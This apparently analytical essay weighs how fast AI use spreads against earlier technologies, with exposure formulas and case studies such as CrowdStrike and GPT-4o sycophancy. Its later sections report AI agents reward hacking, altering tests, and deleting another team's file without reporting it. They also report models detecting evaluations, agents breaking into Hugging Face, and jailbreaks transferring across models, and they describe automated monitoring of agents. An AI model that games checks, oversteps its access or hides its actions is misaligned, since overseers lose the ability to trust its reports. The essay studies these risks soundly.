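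Extended to 2022, these trends imply that a new technology would take about 8 years to reach 10% of households and 10.5 years to reach 30%. Epoch AI estimates that 10% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly after slightly less than two years, and 30% about six months later. ChatGPT therefore spread about four times as fast as the trends imply. The gap is probably even larger, because a family of four needs only one microwave to count as a household that has one, while each member has to start using ChatGPT separately.

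The trend toward faster adoption is less certain. Epoch AI fitted it only to technologies that had reached 70% of households by 2005, when the data end. This excludes the internet, the fastest predecessor and the one most similar to AI. Adoption times have also shortened only for the higher levels of adoption, while the time to reach the first 10% shows no clear decline over the century.

Epoch AI's reply is evidence against the claim that AI is merely following an old trend, but it does not answer the objection that electricity and telephones needed wires, and that PCs had to be built, shipped and bought. When ChatGPT appeared, almost 97% of working-age Americans lived in a household with internet access. From the first day, AI could use devices and networks that had taken decades to put in place. This helps explain AI's speed and makes other software a closer comparison than hardware.

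### Software that arrives over a network

ChatGPT is often said to have been the fastest-growing consumer app in history when it reached 100 million users in about two months. Epoch AI names two plausible exceptions: the game Pokémon Go, whose 100 million figure counts downloads, not users, and Threads, Meta's social network, launched in July 2023.

Threads collected 100 million sign-ups in five days. Anyone with an account on Instagram, Meta's photo-sharing service, could join with a few taps, and Instagram had well over a billion users. But before the end of July, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told employees that more than half of Threads' users had stopped coming back. The web analytics firm Similarweb estimated that daily users on Android phones fell from about 49 million on 7 July to about 10 million a month later. Threads then grew again more slowly, reaching 400 million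 monthly users by August 2025.

The record of Threads fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point that people take much longer to change their habits than a company takes to release a product. Sign-ups matter little for judging danger, because a fault can only harm people who use the product. The comparison with Threads makes ChatGPT's first two months look less unusual, but the next two years look more unusual because ChatGPT's early growth lasted and that of Threads did not.

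Zoom, a video-calling program, grew because people suddenly needed it. It had at most 10 million meeting participants a day in December 2019, 200 million in March 2020, when the pandemic closed offices and schools, and 300 million in April. These figures overstate the number of people, since someone who joined three meetings was counted three times. Use doubled about every three weeks between December and March, far faster than generative AI has spread at any time since its first months.

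Almost at once, strangers began breaking into lessons and meetings to shout abuse or show pornography. Journalists also found that Zoom's iPhone app was sending data to Facebook, and that its calls lacked the advertised end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented Zoom itself from listening in. Zoom had built the program mainly for companies with their own IT departments, and its chief executive, Eric Yuan, admitted that he had not foreseen everyone else using it. On 1 April he announced that Zoom would add no new features for 90 days and that all its engineers would work on security and privacy instead. Use of the product kept growing during the freeze.

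Zoom corrected faults faster when users could see them. Everyone in a meeting notices an intruder, and within days of Yuan's announcement Zoom had turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for many accounts. Users could not see that end-to-end encryption was missing. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, Zoom had been misleading them about its encryption since at least 2016. It did not offer end-to-end encryption until October 2020. Zoom's sudden growth exposed far more people to this fault, but it also attracted the researchers and reporters who found it.

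### What a normal speed would prove

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, writes that people are adopting AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026, a talk published in his newsletter, How to Think About Technology). If he is right, forecasters can learn something from earlier adoption curves, and predictions of an overnight transformation of the economy deserve doubt. But a normal pace would not show that the risks are under control, because ordinary software has sometimes spread at an ordinary pace and contributed to terrible harm.

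Facebook in Myanmar is the clearest example. Until the government opened the mobile phone market in 2014, few people there had internet access, and a SIM card could cost hundreds of dollars. When the price fell to about $1.50, millions of people bought their first phone, often with Facebook already installed, and for many of them Facebook was the internet. Reuters found in a 2018 investigation that Facebook had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar in 2015, but early that year it had only two people who could review posts in Burmese. Researchers and activists had been warning the company since 2013 that people were using the platform to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority.

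By mid-2018 Facebook had about 60 reviewers for its roughly 18 million users in Myanmar. It had added reviewers much faster than the number of users grew, but it had started with almost none and added them too late. In August 2017 Myanmar's army had begun a campaign of killing and burning that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. A United Nations fact-finding mission called Facebook a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. The mission did not determine how much of the violence the posts had caused, and the army might well have attacked without them. Later in 2018 Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence.

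Faster adoption does not always do more harm. The number of Facebook users in Myanmar took more than two years to double between 2015 and 2018, while Zoom's use doubled in three weeks in early 2020, yet the disaster was in Myanmar. Zoom's engineers could understand the complaints, its most visible fault was easy to fix, and the company put its whole engineering staff on the problem. Facebook could hardly read what its users in Myanmar were writing, so the risk went unmanaged even though growth was ordinary for a popular app in a country that had just come online.

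*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) begins its list of common misunderstandings with the idea that "normal" means mundane or predictable. A normal speed of deployment would be reassuring only if people could also find and fix AI's faults about as well as those of earlier software, and there are at least three reasons to doubt that they can.

### Where AI differs from earlier software

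Most software does one kind of thing. A fault in a payroll program affects pay, and the people who run payrolls know what to look for. Generative AI is used for a much wider range of tasks. Bick and colleagues found that in every broad occupational group, between 15% and 50% of workers used it in 2024. Computer use in 1984 was more concentrated. More than half of workers used computers in three of these groups, but fewer than a tenth did in two others. The same fault in an AI model can therefore appear in many occupations at once and look different in each, and no single profession sees enough cases to recognise the pattern.

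Generality also makes testing harder, because developers cannot test uses they have not thought of. Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because the developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Neither mistake did much damage, but the companies missed both even though they look obvious in hindsight.

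A second difference is that AI models can change their behaviour after release in ways that nobody can list. Other software also updates quickly. Epoch AI found that developers who pay for Anthropic's models move almost entirely to the newest one within two months, while half of eligible iPhones switched to a new version of Apple's operating system in about five weeks. But the engineers who update an operating system mostly know which parts they have rewritten. When a company retrains a model, the model's answers can shift on any subject, including ones the company never meant to change. A hospital that carefully checked last year's model therefore can't fully rely on those results for this year's. However, updates also let a company deliver a repair to every user within hours, which no maker of cars or medicines can do.

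Finally, AI agents *act without review*. Older software did too, and it could go badly wrong. Automated trading is thought to have contributed to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when a price moves too far too quickly. They could define these limits in advance because everything the software did was a trade at a recorded price. An agent that can send emails, change code and move files has no single number to monitor, so anyone building a circuit breaker for it must first decide what should trigger it.

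## Whether high-stakes uses spread more slowly

Rapid growth in AI use would be less worrying if people adopted it most slowly where mistakes do the most damage. Narayanan and Kapoor believe this is the case, and in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay they predict that slow adoption will remain the norm in high-consequence tasks. If they are right, AI use in hospitals and courts will grow slowly even while it doubles every few months in software, and people will have time to find faults before they affect many patients or defendants.

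### Speed limits at each stage

The argument covers the three stages of AI progress that Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish: inventing a method, building a product and getting people to use it.

The cost of computing power and the need for experiments both slow invention. An AI system probably has to try things out on real people to discover something new about drugs or economic policy, and society limits the scale of such experiments.

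Developers build products by trial and error, so the harm an error could do limits how fast they can work. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed a few hours because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round.

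New technology spreads slowly even where mistakes aren't dangerous, because organisations have to rearrange their work to use it. Factories had electric dynamos for decades before productivity rose much, because the gains came only after owners redesigned the whole building around the production line. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulators add further delays. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems.

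Safety therefore slows both product building and diffusion, most of all where errors do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor add that market forces have the same effect, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. This holds only if the business itself bears the losses from its mistakes. They acknowledge that mining, meatpacking and steamboat companies all competed by cutting corners on safety while others bore the consequences, until regulation stopped them.

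### Fifty predictive systems and a sepsis alarm

Their main evidence is their earlier paper *Against Predictive Optimization*, which lists about 50 uses of software that helps decide how to treat people by predicting what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child will be mistreated. Most of these systems use regression, a decades-old statistical technique that computes a score from a few hand-picked factors. More complex machine learning is rare, and none of the systems uses a transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

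This is good evidence that new methods are slow to reach such decisions. It is weaker evidence that the decisions are not being automated, since Narayanan and Kapoor also write that these applications have proliferated. A wrong score from an old formula can still keep a defendant in jail, although a simple formula is easier to inspect. The list also deliberately excludes chatbots, so it cannot show how fast doctors or lawyers adopt them.

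Their best-known example is a tool from Epic, which makes software for hospital records. The tool warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. In old records, the tool could therefore "predict" cases that a doctor had already recognised, but on a ward the warning has to come before the doctor acts, when that clue isn't yet available.

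Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to explain why hospitals are right to be careful with complex models. But the tool still reached hospitals, despite the limits that slow adoption. Slow diffusion gives people time to find such a fault, but it protects patients only if someone uses that time to test the tool under real conditions.

### The reply: look at the boldest

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the most direct reply. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI comes to speed up its own development. The paper argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones determine the speed of adoption. Its first example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an untested update in 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down,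 then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts.

The example shows that a company can be reckless, but people rarely stake a life or a livelihood on what Grok tells them. The boldest adopter sets the pace for everyone else if competitors have to follow it, or if the damage reaches people who never dealt with it, but this isn't always the case. A reckless hospital, for example, mainly endangers its own patients.

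The second part of the reply is stronger. Sepsis alarms and reoffending scores were central to the debate in the 2010s, when an institution had to buy and install AI before anyone could use it. Chatbots don't require that, and according to the AI Futures Project, professionals have simply started using them, often against their employer's policy. It cites three surveys, in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, the share of legal professionals who used AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

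The figure for doctors does not support the claim. It comes from a poll of 107 doctors by the trade publication Fierce Healthcare and the doctors' social network Sermo (epocrates, *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making*, 2024). About 80 of them used general-purpose chatbots for clinical decisions, but the share among all doctors must be lower because only doctors who already used these chatbots could take part (American Hospital Association, *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?*, 2024).

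The other two figures count people who use AI for any purpose, so they are at best upper limits on high-stakes use. A lawyer who has a chatbot shorten an email counts as much as one who has it find precedents. Some lawyers clearly do rely on chatbots for important work, because they have had to admit in court that the cases they cited don't exist, but we can't tell from these admissions how many other lawyers do the same.

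For government, the AI Futures Project points to the suspicion that officials used a chatbot to work out President Trump's tariffs in 2025. The government denies that they did, though four popular models suggested much the same method when asked. The evidence is thin, but the example shows a weakness in measuring AI by hours of use. One official could set a country's trade policy with a chatbot in a single session, which would not show up in statistics on working hours.

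### What doctors use AI for

Better data on doctors have since appeared. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,692 US doctors, whom it questioned in January and February. Its headline figure, 81%, is for "any awareness or use" and includes 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. The share who used AI for at least one of 17 listed purposes was 72%, up from 48% in 2024. The most common purposes were these:

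| What US doctors use AI for | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts and visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

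In 2024, doctors were about as likely to use AI for diagnosis as for summarising research or charts. By 2026, the share using it to summarise research had tripled and the share using it to summarise charts had more than doubled, but the share using it for diagnosis had risen by only five percentage points. This is better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument than their list of predictive systems, because it compares uses within one profession, and doctors can use a chatbot for all of them.

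The 17% for diagnosis, however, is too low as an estimate of high-stakes use in medicine, because tasks that sound routine can also put patients at risk. Discharge instructions tell a patient which drugs to take at home, and a wrong dose there can do as much harm as a wrong diagnosis. A doctor may also choose a treatment based on a summary of the standard of care.

Other surveys report different totals but a similar pattern. In Verasight's *Physicians Survey* of 840 doctors in 2025, 54% said they did not use AI in their practice, and 21% said they used it for clinical decision support, which includes predicting patients' risks. It is therefore reasonable to estimate that about one doctor in five uses AI to help diagnose patients or choose their treatment.

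Both surveys probably miss some unofficial use. The American Medical Association asked which uses doctors "incorporate into your practice", and a doctor who asks a chatbot about a puzzling case on a phone between appointments may not count that. More than three quarters of the doctors used AI at least weekly outside work, so most of them have easy access to a chatbot.

The company that makes OpenEvidence, a tool that answers medical questions partly from journal articles, estimates that 40% of US doctors use it every day (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). That is hard to reconcile with the 39% of doctors who report using any AI for research summaries, unless nearly all of them use OpenEvidence daily. Either the company overcounts its users or doctors use more AI than they report, or both.

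### Two ways into a hospital

When a hospital buys an AI tool, its medical director meets the people affected, formally approves the tool and signs a contract. Technicians then connect it to the hospital's systems, and doctors attend training. Each step gives someone a chance to ask whether the tool works on this hospital's patients, who is liable if it fails, and where the data go. The Epic case shows that hospitals can still miss a fault after asking these questions.

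A doctor who opens a chatbot skips all of this. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that overlapping safeguards, including malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation, still prevent widespread irresponsible use in medicine. Liability and professional codes bind doctors whatever tool they use. Device regulation offers little protection here, because it applies to products made for medical purposes, and a general-purpose chatbot is not sold as one.

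In the American Medical Association's survey, 71% of doctors were somewhat or very concerned about patients' privacy when they used AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools their institution provided. More than a quarter had received no training in AI from any source.

When individuals use a model on their own, there is also no central record of its use. Suppose an update makes a model overlook a dangerous combination of drugs. A hospital that installed the model can switch it off and look up which patients it affected. If 200 doctors in a city used the same model on their phones, nobody has a list of those patients. Lawsuits don't solve this problem, because a patient can only sue over a mistake that someone has noticed. So individual use increases exposure and probably also means mistakes take longer to correct.

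People in other occupations delegate important work too. More than half of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude involved people handing over consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). "Consequential" is a looser term than "high-stakes", and the sample included Claude Code, whose users delegate more than most. Still, the finding counts against the idea that people give AI only trivial work.

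### Checking a treatment plan

A member of the AI Futures Project who is a doctor reports that he and a growing number of colleagues type in a treatment plan and ask the AI to check it for problems. The project considers this a deeper use of AI than a sepsis score. Narayanan and Kapoor consider second opinions from a chatbot well-founded, because even an unreliable system can be very helpful for finding errors.

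Suppose a doctor writes 1,000 treatment plans, and 20 of them contain a dangerous mistake. A chatbot finds 12 of them, and the doctor fixes those. It also raises some false alarms, one of which leads the doctor to replace a good plan with a harmful one. The patients end up with 9 dangerous plans instead of 20, although the chatbot missed 8 mistakes and caused another.

Suppose the doctor comes to rely on the check and writes less carefully, so that 50 plans contain a dangerous mistake. The chatbot still finds 60% of them, which leaves 20, and the false alarm brings the total to 21. The patients are slightly worse off than without the chatbot. In this example, the benefit disappears once the doctor's own mistakes more than double.

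It matters whether doctors make their own treatment plan before consulting a chatbot. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells medical reference tools, asked Microsoft's Copilot how to treat a urinary tract infection and deliberately left out that the imaginary patient was pregnant. Copilot recommended antibiotics that could have harmed the fetus, the American Hospital Association reports. A doctor who had already drawn up a plan for a pregnant patient would probably have noticed the problem, but one who started from the chatbot's answer might not have.

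In the Sermo poll, 97% of doctors said they did at least some vetting of what the chatbot told them, but "some" could mean a quick search. In the American Medical Association's survey, 28% of doctors were seriously concerned about losing their own skills, and 70% were seriously concerned about skill loss among medical students and trainees.

Using AI to check a doctor's plan is a high-stakes use as defined here, because one wrong answer can kill a patient if the doctor acts on it. The AI Futures Project is right to count it as a high-stakes use that spread without anyone's approval, but that doesn't make it evidence of recklessness. Patients probably benefit as long as doctors make their own plan first.

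### Inside AI companies

The AI Futures Project regards AI companies as the most important adopters. They know how to use the models, face little regulation and don't have to wait for a public release. Adoption can be fast under these conditions, as it has been at Anthropic. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which draws on Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about once a month.

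Claude's share of the code doesn't show who made the decisions. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a "contribution" or explain how much of the code goes into use without human changes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closer to measuring delegation. It rates research and development work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of the work was at this level in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work had reached full autonomy.

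Even inside AI companies, using more AI does not speed everything up equally. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is far less than the 45-fold increase in code, though the two figures cover different periods. Something other than writing code must be limiting development, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The speed limits they describe seem to restrain what AI achieves inside these companies much more than how widely the companies use it.

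In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, nearly six for every employee. An automatic monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on how well the automated systems choose those 50.

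This work is high-stakes mainly because a fault could get out of the company, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, or get into the next model and reach its users. In most of this work, one bad line of code could not kill someone. Anthropic warns in its filing that using AI to build AI could pose a considerable safety risk. In November, Amodei proposed a waiting period for the internal use of much more capable models, which would give AI companies the kind of delay that hospitals already have.

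### Attackers

Criminals face even fewer delays. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers can do damage without first getting an organisation to change how it works. They need no committee approval or staff training. They can also often use tools too unreliable for a hospital, because software that fails nine times out of ten still succeeds about a hundred times in a thousand attempts.

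Kapoor and Narayanan therefore base their case about misuse on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can withstand attacks and recover, rather than on slow diffusion. Programs that anyone could download have for years been far better than unaided people at finding security flaws. Defenders used them routinely and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. In biology, an attacker who gets good advice from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skills, and governments can make each of these harder to acquire.

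These are good reasons to doubt that attackers will always win, but attackers still have a head start. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, because many of them are poorly defended. They also estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting access to the best models gives defenders little extra time. A hospital that takes two years to approve any new software is well protected against a bad sepsis alarm, but it will take just as long to approve a tool that finds security flaws in its network, unless it handles security tools differently.

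### Where slow diffusion can be relied on

The claim that high-stakes uses spread more slowly holds best for systems that an institution has to buy, connect to its own records and answer for, such as sepsis alarms and reoffending scores. Someone other than the user can reject these systems and has reason to fear the consequences of a mistake. The claim holds only partly for professionals acting on their own. Doctors have taken up AI more slowly for diagnosis than for summaries, but no one had to approve either use, and caution that depends on habit can fade as the models improve. The claim does not hold for AI companies' internal use, and it was never meant to cover attackers.

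Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. The AI Futures Project lists the military as one of three key adopters, but its evidence is $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed in 2025 with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The contracts show that the department wants the technology, but they don't show how much soldiers already rely on it. Neither side has shown how fast AI is spreading in the uses where a single error could kill the most people.

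## How rapid spread multiplies the harm from a fault

If use of a system keeps doubling while a fault goes uncorrected, most of the harm comes near the end of that period. The longer the correction takes relative to the doubling time, the more growth adds to the total harm.

### Exposure before correction

Suppose a company releases a system with a hidden fault to N users, and the fault starts doing harm at once. The number of users doubles every d months, so after t months it is N × 2^(t/d). The correction takes L months. Adding up the users over that whole period (in mathematical terms, integrating from 0 to L) gives the exposure in person-months:

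Exposure = N × (d / ln 2) × (2^(L/d) − 1)

Consider a system that starts with one million users and doubles its users every six months. A fault that takes two months to correct results in about 2.25 million person-months of exposure, while one that takes 24 months results in about 130 million. Taking 12 times as long to correct the fault therefore results in about 58 times as much exposure.

| Correction time | L/d | Exposure if use stays flat | Exposure if use doubles every six months | Increase due to growth |
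|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1/3 | 2 million | 2.25 million | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 1 | 6 million | 8.7 million | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 2 | 12 million | 26 million | 2.2 times |
| 24 months | 4 | 24 million | 130 million | 5.4 times |
| 48 months | 8 | 48 million | 2.2 billion | 46 times |

The last column depends only on the ratio L/d, the number of times use doubles before the correction. When the ratio is below one, growth adds less than 50% to the exposure, so a company can do little to reduce harm by slowing its sales. At a ratio of four or more, growth accounts for most of the exposure. Halving the doubling time from six months to three increases the exposure by only 13% if the correction takes two months, but multiplies it by 8.5 if the correction takes 24.

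Hurrying a repair is worthwhile even when it is already late. In the 24-month case, more than half of the exposure arises in the last six months, so a repair after 18 months would cut the total from 130 million person-months to about 61 million.

The relevant doubling time depends on what people use the system for. At its current growth rate, the number of AI users worldwide would double in a little over three years, while GitHub pull requests involving AI agents recently doubled about every two months. If correcting a fault takes six months, the first rate adds about 6% to the total exposure over that period, compared with no growth, and the second more than triples it.

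### Where the formula breaks

Growth eventually slows. If the system in the example is limited to ten million users, its adoption follows an S-curve, and the exposure over 24 months is about 79 million person-months instead of 130 million. If nearly everyone who wants a product already has it, the exposure is the number of users times the correction time.

The fault rate and the severity of faults, which determine how much harm a given exposure causes, can also change. If use doubles every six months and developers halve the fault rate in the same time, the number of faults per month stays level. If the fault rate also doubles every six months, perhaps because people give the system harder tasks, there are 8.5 times as many faults over 24 months as there would be at a constant fault rate.

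A more serious objection is that the formula treats the correction time L as fixed, but more users can find a fault sooner. Suppose people notice a fault after ten million person-months of use, and the repair then takes two months. If use doubles every six months, they notice the fault after 6.6 months, and the total exposure is about 15 million person-months. If it doubles every three months, they notice it after 5.2 months, and the total is about 18 million. The faster growth adds only about a quarter to the total exposure, all of it during the repair.

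This reassurance applies mainly to faults that users can recognise. Extra users do little to speed up the discovery of harm that takes a fixed time to appear, such as the gradual loss of a doctor's skills, or of faults that no one is looking for. The original formula is a better guide in those cases.

### Why testing misses rare faults

Companies test AI systems before release, but a test can reveal only faults that are common enough to occur during it. If a system's true fault rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the fault rate of a system that had no failures. At any higher rate, the trials would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

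If a system is used 10,000 times in a trial without a fault, we can be 95% confident that its fault rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate is one in a million, a trial of that size has a 99% chance of finding no faults. Once customers use the system a billion times a day, the fault will occur about 1,000 times a day, and the trial would not have ruled out 300,000 times a day.

To bring the bound down to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure. A computer can generate that many answers, but someone or something must also judge whether each is right, which is hard for a medication list. At a billion uses a day, customers reach three million uses in less than five minutes. Rare faults therefore appear far sooner in wide use than in most tests, but customers suffer them.

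The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers reword 100 questions to make 10,000, and the fault depends on the subject rather than the wording, they have effectively run only 100 trials, and the bound is 3%.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even a million clean trials are weak evidence of how it will behave with customers.

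### One model behind many products

Products with different names often run on the same model. A bank's customer service assistant, a school's tutoring program and a hospital's letter-writing tool may all send their requests to one AI company's model. A fault in that model can then appear in all three on the same day, which is called *shared failure*.

Sharing a model makes failures happen together, even if it doesn't raise the average amount of harm. Suppose 100 hospitals each lose their AI system on one day in 100. An average of one hospital a day is without its system, whether the hospitals use separate systems or the same one. If the systems fail independently, more than four hospitals are affected at once on only about one day in 300, and neighbouring hospitals can take their patients. If all 100 depend on one model, they all lose it on the same days, and no neighbouring hospital is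 unaffected and able to help.

Shared faults also make second opinions less useful. If two unrelated checkers each miss 10% of mistakes, about 1% of mistakes will get past both. If both checkers run on the same model, the second will probably miss most of what the first missed, and the share that gets past both could stay close to 10%.

Buying the second system from another supplier helps, though it may help less than buyers hope. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports on contests in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models. Models from different companies therefore do not fail independently, although accidental faults may overlap less than weaknesses that attackers search for.

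Sharing one system also has an advantage, because a single repair reaches every product built on it. A hundred separate systems would each need their own repair, and some hospitals would get theirs late.

### Two faulty updates

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, writes that safety incidents can now spread worldwide in hours. Two well-documented updates to widely used products, one to ordinary software and the other to an AI model, caused incidents that spread this quickly.

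CrowdStrike makes security software that companies install on their computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows computers a small file meant to help detect new kinds of attack, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The computers that loaded it crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update hit 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many that airlines, hospitals and banks depended on.

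The fault was obvious, and CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that could no longer start had no way to download a repair. Staff had to apply the recommended fix to each machine by hand unless they found a way to automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows sensors (the programs installed on customers' computers) were online on 24 July, and about 99% on 29 July. These percentages compare all sensors with the week before, including any that never crashed, so they make the recovery of the crashed machines look somewhat faster than it was.

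On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was *sycophantic*: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the causes. Among other changes, OpenAI had begun to reward the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

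By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and users were complaining widely, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). That night the company reduced the problem by changing the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first, and paying users got it back later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

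| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | 8.5 million computers | Up to 500 million weekly users |
| First sign of the fault | Crashes within minutes | Unease among testers before release |
| Time until withdrawal was complete | 78 minutes | About five days |
| Work left after withdrawal | Ten days of repairs, many by hand | None on the model; effects on users unknown |

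At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If all of them had used the faulty version for five days, their exposure would have totaled about 80 million person-months. The true figure is lower, because the release was gradual and not everyone used ChatGPT on those days. Even so, exposure can be large without any growth in users. The invented system, which started with one million users, took about 20 months to accumulate as much exposure.

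Neither fault was rare, so the 3/n bound doesn't explain why the companies missed them. CrowdStrike's program was written for a different set of inputs from the one it received. This Week Health's *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update* says the early tests missed this because they used wildcards, which match any input. More tests of the same kind would have passed too.

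OpenAI made a different mistake. The tests a model had to pass before release didn't include one for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but a trial with a small group of users went well, and the company trusted the trial. That trial measured whether users were pleased, rather than whether the answers were good for them. People often enjoy flattery, so a bigger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. A staged release, which starts with a small share of customers, would probably have stopped CrowdStrike's update, but OpenAI's trial was in effect a staged release and didn't stop the faulty model.

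The GPT-4o update was easier to reverse, because the model ran on OpenAI's computers and users had nothing to install. But restoring the old model could not undo decisions people had already made on the updated model's advice. OpenAI did not publish a count of such cases, so nobody can say which of the two updates did more harm.

### How often agents cheat

Estimating harm from exposure requires a fault rate. Public figures now exist for one kind of fault in AI agents, *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is checked instead of doing the work. For example, an agent asked to write a program might alter the test the program is supposed to pass.

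The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space on a shared storage system. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

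| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The choice of model can matter more than the pace of deployment. The worst model cheats at nearly 80 times the rate of the best. If those rates hold in real work, a company that switched from the worst to the best could double its use six times and still have fewer cheating agents than before.

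Small differences between models mean less. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may cheat less than some models ranked above it or about as much as Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that even a low rate of cheating adds up, because agents meet chances to cheat "many times a day in ordinary work". This is plausible, but the total depends on how often those chances arise, which is unknown. Suppose a firm's employees give agents 60,000 tasks a week and one task in 100 offers a chance to cheat. At a cheating rate of 0.8%, agents would cheat about five times a week, and at 62.8%, about 377 times. If every task offered a chance, both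 figures would be 100 times as high.

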